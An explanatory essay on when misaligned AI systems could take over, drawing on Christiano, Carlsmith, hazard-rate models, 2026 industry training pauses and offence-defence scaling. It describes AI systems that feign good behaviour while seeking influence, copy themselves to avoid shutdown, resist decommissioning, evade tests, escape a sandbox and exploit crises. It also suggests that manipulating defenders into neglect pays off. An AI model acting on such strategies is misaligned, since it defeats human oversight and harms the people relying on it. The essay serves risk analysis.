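# Would misaligned AI systems eventually be able to take over, and what decides when?

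## What the takeover threshold is

The takeover threshold is the point at which AI systems with goals that people would reject become strong enough that they would probably succeed if they tried to take over. In a takeover, such systems come to make the most consequential decisions about the future, and people cannot reverse it. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably share the goals of the people who build and oversee them. No one has yet shown a method that would work on systems far more capable than their makers. If no one finds one, and AI systems keep growing stronger and doing more of the world's work, systems with other goals may eventually reach the threshold.

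### The terms

An AI system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers and overseers want, even if it never hurts anyone. For example, a police force might install a system to reduce crime, and the system might instead learn to reduce complaints about crime by making them tedious to file.

An influence-seeking system tries to gain or keep power because power helps with almost any goal it has. For example, a trading program seeks influence if it copies itself to an outside server so that nobody can switch it off before it makes its profit. Influence includes money, computers and weapons as well as persuasion. Many misaligned systems would not seek it. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to hack into it.

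A mostly aligned system may have lesser faults, but it reliably sides with humans in a conflict over control. For example, an office assistant that flatters its users and sometimes invents a reference is still mostly aligned if it alerts people when another system tries to disable its logs.

AI systems would have taken over if they ran the water, the banks and the police, decided who got what, and left no group of people with any means of replacing them. If an AI system locked a city's engineers out of the waterworks for a week, that would be a serious accident but not a takeover.

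Policy documents mostly use the term "loss of control" instead, and they differ on whether the loss has to be permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the International AI Safety Report describes a loss with no clear path back, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that. The study's own scale runs from deviations that are easy to contain, through "bounded" losses that people can contain at great cost, to a "strict" loss such as human extinction. The study left human disempowerment out of scope, so its scale does not clearly cover a takeover that people survive.

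*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that societies lose control of things all the time and can also recover from a loss caused by AI, provided that they have systems at every relevant level to absorb the failure, reset and rebuild. Takeover is still possible on this view, but the argument suggests that the threshold rises as people get better at recovering, because misaligned systems must then be more capable to make a loss of control permanent.

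Decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means enough superiority for one actor or coalition to overcome all opposition. A state that had the world's only nuclear weapons and could stop anyone else from building them would come close. A single AI system could have such an advantage, but many systems might also cross the takeover threshold together without any one of them having it.

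### Christiano's story

The question of a threshold grew out of a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *What failure looks like* (2019). Its first half describes a slow decline in which AI systems keep getting better at whatever people can measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and people lose the ability to steer. This is an "accumulative" loss, as opposed to a "decisive" one, in the terms that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) collects from later work. It can happen without anyone trying to take control, whereas the second half of the post is about systems that do try.

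During training, machine learning tries out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own ends will score well too, because doing good work gets it deployed and trusted. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals lead to influence-seeking and only a narrow set matches what was intended, which suggests it would happen often. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

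While influence-seeking AI systems are weak, they behave well. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice, so people give them more to do. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company absconds with the money or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being decommissioned. People deal with these cases as they come up. But if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting influence. Suppressing influence-seeking systems also depends on understanding them better than they understand the tests meant to catch them. Once AI systems outthink people, other AI systems have to do that job, and they come from the same kind of training. Christiano adds that a society good at stopping small failures may never have a medium-sized one to serve as a warning.

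Eventually people depend so much on AI systems that they could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many of the systems fail at once. Systems that gained by cooperating may now gain more from what they would control after a collapse. A few break away, probably during a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack, and more follow as the disturbance spreads. Afterwards people face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of. This could also happen quietly, with military leaders finding that an order has been ignored, and then that their order to respond has been ignored too.

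The story gives little detail, as readers of the post pointed out, and it assumes that people fail to solve alignment. In a talk on the same theme, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative and said such outcomes had a "tens of percent" chance rather than being very likely.

### One fast system or many slower ones

Christiano wrote against an older picture, in which a single AI system improves so quickly that it outclasses everyone in a world otherwise much like today's. In that picture, the threshold is the moment when the system gains a decisive strategic advantage. Because the system starts from almost nothing, it needs extraordinary abilities to get there. People have no time to try out fixes, so it hardly matters whether the fixes would have worked.

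In Christiano's version, people give the systems their power over a period of years. By the time people lose control, the systems already run factories, networks and investment firms, so they can take over with less ability than the lone system would need. However, this version has to assume that people keep deploying the systems despite the warnings. The usual explanation is competition, because a firm or country that stops will fall behind. The two scenarios can also be combined, since one system among many might buy more hardware, use it to improve itself and become much more capable than the rest.

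The systems' goals also affect the timing. Systems whose only goal is to make their measurements look good have to keep them looking good while they gain control, which takes considerable skill. Systems like those in the second half of Christiano's essay only need to prevent people from taking back control, so they probably reach the threshold sooner. They reach it sooner still if they share goals or cooperate well, because each system can then be weaker.

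Which picture is more accurate depends a good deal on how fast AI capabilities grow. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities escalate very fast. Somewhat weaker AIs would already exist by then, some of them at the same company, and they would have worked on security and monitoring aimed partly at the new system.

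In both pictures, misaligned systems could take over without an army capable of defeating a united humanity. Humanity is not united, and as one reply in the discussion under *What failure looks like* puts it, "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". The threshold is therefore probably lower than a military victory would require, and depends on how divided people are and how dependent they are on AI at the time.

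### Being able, trying and succeeding

People often say that an AI "could take over" when they mean one of three things: that it is able to, that it would try, or that it would succeed. An employee may know how to break into her company's payment system but never do it because she likes her job, or she may try and get caught. Ability is also a matter of degree. Carlsmith notes that talking about what an AI "can do" blurs the difference between an attempt that is highly likely to work and one that merely has some chance. You might be able to rob the local drug store and get away with it, but whether you would want to depends heavily on how difficult it is.

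The takeover threshold is the point at which a misaligned AI system would probably succeed if it tried to take over. The attempt point is when trying becomes worthwhile by the system's own goals. It may come after the threshold if the system does well enough under human control to leave things alone, or before it if the system prefers poor odds now to whatever it expects from waiting. An attempt before the threshold would probably fail, and people would learn something from the failure. Whether an attempt succeeds also depends on luck, so an early attempt could succeed and a later one could fail.

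Christiano relies on this separation in his talk. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could eventually take over. Those futures are good because the systems would not try, and because people waited until they had grounds for confidence about that. He also thought that if every system trained with deep learning had turned against people at once at the time of the talk, people would probably have been all right. That was an off-the-cuff judgement of a kind that goes out of date quickly, and he expected it to become less safe to rely on as AI systems grew more sophisticated.

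### Vulnerability comes before the threshold

The takeover threshold lies within a wider condition that Carlsmith calls "global vulnerability". In this condition, continued human control depends on AIs not choosing to seek power, on the success of active efforts to restrict what they can do, or on some mixture of the two. The world is globally vulnerable if some AI, or some set of AIs, would have a non-trivial chance of ending human control if a developer took no precautions at all.

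That condition is easier to meet than the takeover threshold. It requires only a real chance of success and ignores defences, while the threshold requires probable success against the defences people actually have. A company whose model could escape and do irreparable harm if nobody watched it would already be vulnerable, even if good monitoring kept the threshold some way off. Carlsmith describes a further stage where people stop trying to block every route. They know the model could break through their security and copy itself elsewhere, and they rely on its motivations to keep it from doing so. He also distinguishes local cases, such as a model that could tamper with its own training to protect its values but could not escape or take over.

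People can be vulnerable to an AI takeover even if the AI systems don't conspire. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the most advanced model at one company goes rogue, people turn to a second company's model for help, and that model goes rogue too, although neither model expected or helped the other to do so.

Carlsmith thinks the default path leads to global vulnerability of some kind. Containing a superintelligent system takes a great deal of thinking of about the same quality, and people would have to get most of it from other AI systems, which would leave them vulnerable to those systems. He allows that people might avoid this by using guards that have no long-term goals, using tools whose workings they can verify, or relying on areas where the defender has such an advantage that weaker minds can contain stronger ones. He doubts that these will be enough, but treats whether people would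 lose control as a separate question.

Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They expect society to end up there unless it carefully manages the pressure to use AI in high-stakes work. The trigger can be a malfunction as well as misalignment, so the state covers more than takeover attempts. They give no probabilities. Much of the practical question depends on the period between vulnerability and the takeover threshold, and neither they nor Carlsmith can say how long it would last.

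### Mixed worlds and the three factors

In 2021, modellers drew the whole debate as a diagram, with arrows leading from hypotheses to catastrophes. The diagram separates catastrophes that follow from a decisive strategic advantage from those in which humans gradually lose influence to many systems, and it shows which beliefs lead to which fears. It cannot locate the takeover threshold, because it leaves out worlds in which some powerful systems are aligned and others are not. The modellers listed this omission themselves, and noted that they had also left out the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control.

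Yet a mixed world is likely. Companies train their systems differently, and Carlsmith points out that when one company's model becomes misaligned, another company's model is more likely to stay aligned if its training methods are different. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined an extreme case in which AI systems have taken over the United States and China but coexist with Japan, where AI assistants and a robot army remain under human control.

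Someone in the same discussion asked whether the threshold would be crossed "sooner or later" if alignment stayed unsolved. The answer was "probably", with considerable uncertainty, because it depended on "a lot of messy details about reality". Three of those details can be considered separately and then together. The first is the offence–defence balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs, relative to the defender's, for a given chance of success. It comes first because it determines how useful any amount of AI power is in a conflict. The second is the misaligned share, the fraction of all effective AI power that misaligned systems hold. These two largely determine where the threshold lies. The third is how influence-seeking systems weigh a gamble against a sure gain, which changes the attempt point but not the threshold. Before considering these details, though, we need an argument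 that the threshold would "eventually" be crossed at all.

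## Whether the threshold must be crossed eventually

People who say that misaligned systems will "eventually" cross the takeover threshold are usually not predicting a date. Their thought is that a danger which comes back every year will catch up with people who wait long enough. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems keep getting more capable.
2. Nobody finds a reliable way to align them.
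3. People keep deploying them in work that matters.
4. In every year, there is some chance that misaligned systems cross the threshold.

The premises about capability, misalignment and deployment are predictions, and a reader may doubt any of them. Even the premise that looks safest, that the yearly chance stays above zero forever, does not support the conclusion as it stands, because the chance could shrink fast enough that the total over all years remains very small.

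### Capability, misalignment and deployment

AI progress probably does not have to stop at the human level. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern chip can run at about two billion cycles a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Faster and bigger hardware does not guarantee better thinking, but AI is not bound by the brain's limits on speed and size.

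The recent pace is high too. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic in 2026 and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that help from AI itself explained much of the speed-up, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate covers only one company and one kind of task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take rapid change seriously but cite sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much. Such delays don't refute the argument, because it sets no deadline. It would fail if progress levelled off for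 good while misaligned systems were still too weak to take over.

Even if alignment stays unsolved, misaligned systems might not want power, and then they could be past the threshold without ever taking over. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that highly capable misaligned systems would seek power, because power helps with most goals. They consider the objection that extreme power may add little to moderate power, while specialised methods often serve a goal better and overthrowing humanity has drawbacks. They answer that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to people, and that some goals are open-ended. A system that wants to have fun tonight needs few resources, but one that wants to maximise pleasure can always use more. A system can also seek power while using specialised methods, just as people drink water to stay alive and also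 look after their health in other ways.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider the possibility that training produces habits triggered by certain situations, rather than a single goal that the system pursues everywhere. They reply that such a system could still plan, and that training may select for habits of grabbing power if those habits are useful. They call the argument credible but do not claim to have established it. A claim about "eventually", though, only requires that some systems seek power, which becomes more likely the longer people keep building systems they cannot align.

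How AI is deployed depends on people's choices. In his talk, Christiano describes a world where AI systems write most code, handle complicated lawsuits and would fight a war if there was one. That world might not be far off, since AI's economic impact would grow from billions of dollars to trillions in ten years if it doubled every year. People would understand less and less of what the systems do, so they would judge them by results. He expects this unless people deliberately change how they deploy AI. He agreed with a listener that people would have a better chance of understanding their systems if they used fewer of them and put more human work into each.

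Competition makes that restraint harder to maintain. Rendall and colleagues write that the fear of being overtaken could push the United States and China to cut corners on safety, but that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right about China, people have more freedom to hold back than talk of a race suggests.

### What a yearly chance adds up to

Statisticians describe a recurring danger by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The event here can be the crossing of the threshold or a takeover itself, since the formula is the same. If the hazard rate at time t is h(t), the chance that the event has happened by time T is

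P(T) = 1 − e^(−H(T)),

where H(T) is the sum (strictly, the integral) of h(t) from 0 to T. All the rates that follow are illustrations of how the formula works, not forecasts.

At a constant 2% a year, H reaches 1 after 50 years, and the chance is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The chance rises to 86% after 100 years and 98% after 200, and approaches 100% over time. This is the case people have in mind when they say "eventually".

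Now suppose the 2% halves every ten years, as it might if people kept getting better at monitoring their systems. H then never exceeds 0.02 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.29, so the chance over all time is only about 25%, even though the chance in any given year never reaches zero.

If the rate declines more slowly, the event can still be certain to happen eventually. If the rate is 0.2/(10 + t), for example, with t in years, it starts at 2%, falls to 1% after ten years and 0.2% after ninety, and keeps falling towards zero. But H grows without limit, so the chance that the event has happened approaches 100%, though it is only about 30% after 50 years and 60% after a thousand. The argument therefore needs yearly chances that add up without limit, because some chance in every year is not enough.

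The rate could also rise if capability grows faster than people's defences. A rate that starts at 2% a year and doubles every ten years gives a 58% chance after 20 years, compared with 33% at a constant 2%. Nobody knows what the rate is. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 2% forever or zero should expect the total chance to approach 50% over time but never exceed it.

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea of a fixed rate because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that it is fundamentally wrong to think of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's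 systems. But he doubts Amodei's further claim that the right choices can make the risks very small, and thinks Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it.

Amodei is right that h(t) is not a constant of nature. But this only helps keep the threshold from eventually being crossed if developers' choices keep lowering the rate as systems become more capable, and if every developer who could cause a takeover makes such choices.

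Researchers may also solve alignment before a takeover happens. Suppose that takeover has a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, that researchers solve alignment at a constant rate of 5% a year, and that solving it ends the danger. The chance that takeover comes first is then 2/(2+5), or about 29%. Halving both rates, to 1% and 2.5%, leaves that chance unchanged and only lengthens the wait. Halving the takeover rate alone lowers it to 1/(1+5), or about 17%. A slowdown therefore makes an eventual takeover less likely only if it reduces the takeover rate proportionally more than the rate of solving alignment.

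### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

Carlsmith got to a number in a different way. His report, which he made public in 2021 and updated in 2022, breaks the risk into six conditions, and he gave each a rough probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
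2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause a great deal of harm, say over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
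6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities and got about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10%. An estimate like this can move a lot because a small change to every probability has a large effect on the product. For example, if each of six conditions had a 60% chance (these are not his numbers), the product would be about 5%, and if each had a 70% chance, it would be about 12%.

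Carlsmith's figure is also lower than an answer to the "eventually" question would be. It covers only the period up to 2070, and it is reduced by the chance that people never build such systems or that alignment turns out to be manageable. If we assume the first three conditions hold, the made-up 60% figures give 22% instead of 5%. Someone who accepts his estimate can therefore still think a takeover is likely in the long run if alignment stays unsolved.

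More recent estimates mostly concern whether the systems will exist in time. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many people now expect this within a decade. Christiano's estimate of the chance of takeover, "tens of percent", is higher than either of Carlsmith's figures, but it has no date, so it is hard to compare with them.

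### Shocks

So far the hazard rate has been given without a cause. Christiano's *What failure looks like* supplies one. In its story, the AI systems break away during a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, both because recovery would first become impossible during such a period of heightened vulnerability and because the shock itself could set off the failure.

The takeover threshold depends on how well people can recover, and a disaster reduces that ability. If the power is out in half the country and the army is busy at the border, nobody has much time to deal with a logistics system that no longer responds to instructions. The threshold may fall for a few months, during which systems that would fail in a normal year could be strong enough to take over.

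Suppose misaligned systems need a strength of 100 to take over in a normal year. They have 60 now and gain 2 points a year, so they would reach 100 in year 20. But a major war or cyberattack lowers the threshold to 70 for a few months, and they reach 70 in year 5. Any such shock after that would let them take over. If shocks come at a rate of 5% a year, the chance of at least one between year 5 and year 20, and so of the threshold being crossed early, is about 53%.

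The shock also spreads, because when a few automated systems fail under conditions unlike anything in their training, they change the conditions for the systems around them, and more of those fail. Frightened people make mistakes too. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without first making a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

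But a shock doesn't have to lead to a takeover. The threshold rises again as people recover, so misaligned systems would have to notice the opportunity and use it in time. A shock that comes while the systems are still weak might persuade people to keep manual controls or switch some of the systems off. Avoiding war would also help, but in the example it only delays the crossing, because the systems cross the threshold in year 20 even without a shock.

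### Outgrowing the world

Christiano thought that, "if we last long enough", people could also lose control to systems that stay within the law, without any open catastrophe. The 2021 diagram of the debate, part of the work summarized in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), includes a purely economic route. The leading AI project grows faster than everyone else, without seizing anything or attacking anyone, until it produces more than half of the world's output. The modellers count that as taking over most of the world.

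If a project has a share x of world output, and its continuous growth rate is g a year above everyone else's, the ratio x/(1 − x) grows at the rate g. Going from 1% to 50% raises this ratio from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/g, or about 4.6/g, years. With g = 1.0, the ratio multiplies by about 2.7 each year, and the project needs about 4.6 years. With g = 0.1, it needs 46. The starting share matters much less, since a project that began at 0.1% would need 6.9 years at the faster rate. These growth rates are illustrations too.

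In the model, the project has to keep its lead over its rivals for that whole time. Current leads are much shorter. WPXI reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. To reach half of world output within a one-year lead, a project that started at 1% would have to grow 99 times as much as the rest of the world in that year. So one project is unlikely to outgrow everyone else soon. But misaligned systems at several competing companies could together pass half of world output without any of the companies needing a lead.

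Half of world output may be far more than a takeover requires, and the modellers used it as an upper limit. Hitler took over Germany mostly by working its political system, without first owning half of its economy. Napoleon built his Grande Armée while taking over Europe, not beforehand. Investors have won control of companies with borrowed money. If AI systems are as good at politics and persuasion as these people were, a small share of output might be enough.

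But half might also be too little, because a project could produce things without controlling them. A company could make half of the world's goods while people still owned its factories, ran the courts and commanded the army, and those people could tax it, break it up or cut off its electricity. The modellers allow that if the political examples are misleading, a project might need actual control of a large part of the world's resources. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% would add only 2.2 years at g = 1.0, provided that nobody stops the project and its growth advantage lasts.

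### How "eventually" can fail

Misaligned systems are certain to cross the threshold eventually only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit and nothing else ends the danger first. These conditions could fail in several ways.

People could stop developing AI while it is still too weak to take over. They would have to stop permanently, or at least until they had solved alignment. A secret project in one country could undo an agreement among all the others.

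Defence could also improve faster than attack as both sides gain AI, so that the threshold moves away faster than misaligned systems approach it.

If researchers solve alignment only shortly before AI systems could take over, the solution would still have to reach systems already in use and developers who would rather not pay for it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

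Finally, the world could reach a stable settlement in which misaligned systems still exist but their share of AI power levels off, or in which states hold each other to limits on what they build. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might itself help to monitor arms-control agreements and let countries make binding commitments. But a settlement can break down. If the risk of that is a constant 0.5% a year, the chance of a breakdown within 200 years is 63%. For a settlement to last, the yearly risk has to fall over time.

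### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies provided some evidence on whether development can be slowed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also pointed to early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability OpenAI classes as critical. A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

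OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models again in the autumn, but by late October it had resumed reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, and was using its most advanced models internally again. It had tightened security and cut frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November it released two new models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile saying some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public, but that neither company had announced a general halt.

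Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei explained the delay in his essay of 30 November. Smaller research projects continued. The company is also testing a rule that bars a new frontier model from helping to improve its successors for 14 days after training, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He does not want a full stop, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

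At about the same time, OpenAI proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that companies would raise the cap as they gained confidence in their safety methods, and would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these rules. It also relies heavily on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

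These events are good evidence that companies can slow down without a government forcing them to. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by pausing, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. But the events are poor evidence that development can stop, because the pauses were partial and lasted weeks, and Amodei's November essay came only weeks after METR had found Anthropic moving twice as fast as the year before. Amodei says voluntary steps by single companies will not be enough, while critics of his proposals worry that regulation would protect established companies from competition, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports.

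Suppose, in the earlier example with takeover at 2% a year and alignment at 5%, that a pause removes all danger of takeover while it lasts and alignment research continues as before. A six-week pause would lower the chance that takeover comes first from 28.6% to 28.4%. A ten-year pause would lower it to about 17%, but Amodei considers a halt of that length infeasible.

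## How attack and defence change as both sides grow stronger

Even if nobody can align AI systems and they keep improving, they may never reach the takeover threshold if people's defences improve faster. It is hard to tell whether defences will, because better AI helps both sides. If a bank and the thieves targeting it both get a tool that finds security holes ten times as fast, the thieves find more ways in, but the bank also closes more of them first. Which side gains more depends on the offence–defence balance.

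### What the balance measures

Most definitions of the offence-defence balance compare the attacker's costs with the defender's. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to win to what the defender has spent. If it takes $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

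Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found hidden assumptions in both definitions. Lynn-Jones's definition implies that the attacker always needs the same ratio of spending to the defender's. If that ratio is 3 to 1, for example, $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio can change with what the defender spends. But under both definitions, victory is all or nothing, and certain once the attacker has spent enough. That doesn't fit a cyberattack on a power grid, which might black out the country, one city or nothing.

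Scholars also disagree about what belongs in the balance. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) note in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that some count only weapons, while others include military doctrine and geography, and that some apply the idea to single campaigns and others to whole wars. The balance can also differ between opponents at the same time. Napoleon's armies moved fast in central Europe because they could live off its farms, but in Russia they were slowed by the long supply columns they needed. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, says the most important misconception about the offence–defence balance is the belief that one exists.

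In 1914, France and Germany both thought that attackers had the advantage, and both attacked. The front lines in the west then hardly moved for most of the war. If general staffs could be that wrong about armies they had trained themselves, a single number for the balance between attack and defence deserves little trust when the conflict is with AI systems that do not exist yet. It is easier to answer whether the attacker in a particular kind of conflict does better or worse when both sides invest more.

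### An invasion with more troops on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe answer it with contest success functions, formulas that turn two sides' strengths into the result of an attack. If A is the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and S some measure of the attacker's success, the function gives the success to expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Investment can mean money, troops or the ability to find software flaws. One way to measure how the balance scales is to hold the ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's fixed and see how the attacker's success changes as both grow. Another is to fix the level of success and calculate how much the attacker must invest to reach it against each level of defence.

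Their first model is a ground invasion. The defender guards a border with N points where the attacker might strike. It does not know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker picks a few points and crowds as many troops into each as will fit, up to a maximum M. Attacking is harder than defending from cover, so the attacker must outnumber the defender at a point by a factor B to break through there. (An old military rule of thumb puts this factor at three.) If aᵢ is the attacker's force at point i, the expected force that gets through is

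E[S] = Σ max(0, aᵢ − B·d), where d = min(M, D/N).

Garfinkel and Dafoe plot how many troops get through as both sides grow equally, using ten points of attack and assuming that each defending unit stops two attacking units. One unit is the most that fits at a point. With one unit each, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point and the attacker sends its whole unit to one of them, so 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 units get through. The total rises to 1.2 with two units each, stays at 1.2 with three, and falls to 0.8 with four. With five or more each, nothing gets through, because the defender has at least half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can fit there.

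When both armies grow equally, the growth favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. Early on, the attacker can exploit gaps in the defender's line. Later the defender has enough troops to fill the gaps, and the attacker has no room to use extra troops.

Before this model, the strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued that an army needs a certain number of troops for a given length of front, and that with fewer, an attacker can easily find weak points. In a much more complex model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, larger forces also help attackers at first and hurt them later. Germany got around France's Maginot Line in 1940 partly because the French had not extended it along the Belgian border, and cost seems to have been a significant reason. With twice the money on both sides,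 the defence might have done notably better. The Normandy landings of 1944 worked partly because the Allies deceived the Germans into spreading their troops over many possible landing sites. With far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have defended each likely beach more easily, while the Allies were already running out of room on one of theirs. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but we can't test how either would have gone with more resources on both sides.

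### Searching for flaws in software

The second model is closer to what AI systems might do. A zero-day is a flaw in software that its developers and users don't know about. The attacker gets one whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose there are N flaws, each unit of effort finds one on average, and the two sides search independently. The expected number of zero-days is then

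E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N.

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the fraction the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when both sides put in one unit, 2.5 at five units each, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten.

The ratio of attacker effort to defender effort also changes. To expect to find one zero-day, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender who puts in one, two units against a defender who puts in five, and ten against a defender who puts in nine. At five units, halfway up the scale, the defender puts in two and a half times as much effort as the attacker, who can still expect to find a flaw. A fixed ratio such as 3:1 can therefore mislead.

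Some security researchers doubt that defenders find anywhere near enough flaws to benefit when both sides improve. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so finding and fixing flaws does little to stop attacks. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the most sophisticated later analysis supports him, though not conclusively. His claim fits their model only where both sides find a small share of the flaws, and in that range better tools for everyone help the attacker.

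### A worked example

A variation on the software model shows how sharply the attacker's chances can change. There are ten flaws. At effort x, each side finds any given flaw with chance 1 − e^(−x), so the early effort finds many flaws and later effort finds fewer and fewer new ones. The attacker needs just one flaw that the defender missed. For a single flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't is (1 − e^(−x))·e^(−x), and the attacker's overall chance of success is

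P = 1 − [1 − (1 − e^(−x))·e^(−x)]^10.

The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real software.

| Effort x on each side | Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.86 | 59% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 38% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.07 | 6% |

The example has the same core as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. In both, if each side finds a fraction q of the flaws, the expected number of zero-days is 10 × q × (1 − q), which peaks when each side finds half of them. In their basic model, effort keeps finding flaws at a constant rate until none remain, so the attacker's chance eventually falls to zero, whereas here it only approaches zero. They report that diminishing returns on effort do not change the basic pattern. They also count zero-days, while the example measures the attacker's chance of getting at least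 one. This makes the middle of the range look worse for the defender, because an attacker with 2.5 expected zero-days is already nearly certain to succeed.

At high effort, the outcome depends almost entirely on the defender. At x = 5, doubling the attacker's effort raises its chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because it already finds nearly every flaw. Halving the defender's effort raises the attacker's chance from 6% to 57%. A misaligned system might therefore gain more by getting defenders to neglect their work than by searching harder for flaws.

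It also matters whether the two sides tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than people do, and that this overlap favours the defender. If, for half of the flaws, the defender always finds whatever the attacker finds, then at x = 0.69 the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw the defender missed falls from 94% to 76%. A defender who uses a copy of the attacking model might get much of this overlap, though the attacker could look in places where it expects the copy not to.

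### When defence catches up, and when it doesn't

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern:

1. A defender who fully covers a point stops the attack there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker gets well ahead of the defender at one point or more.
4. The attacker gains something by breaking through at a single point, and nothing if it breaks through nowhere.

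A conflict may show the same pattern without meeting all four, but each gives a way to check whether defence will catch up.

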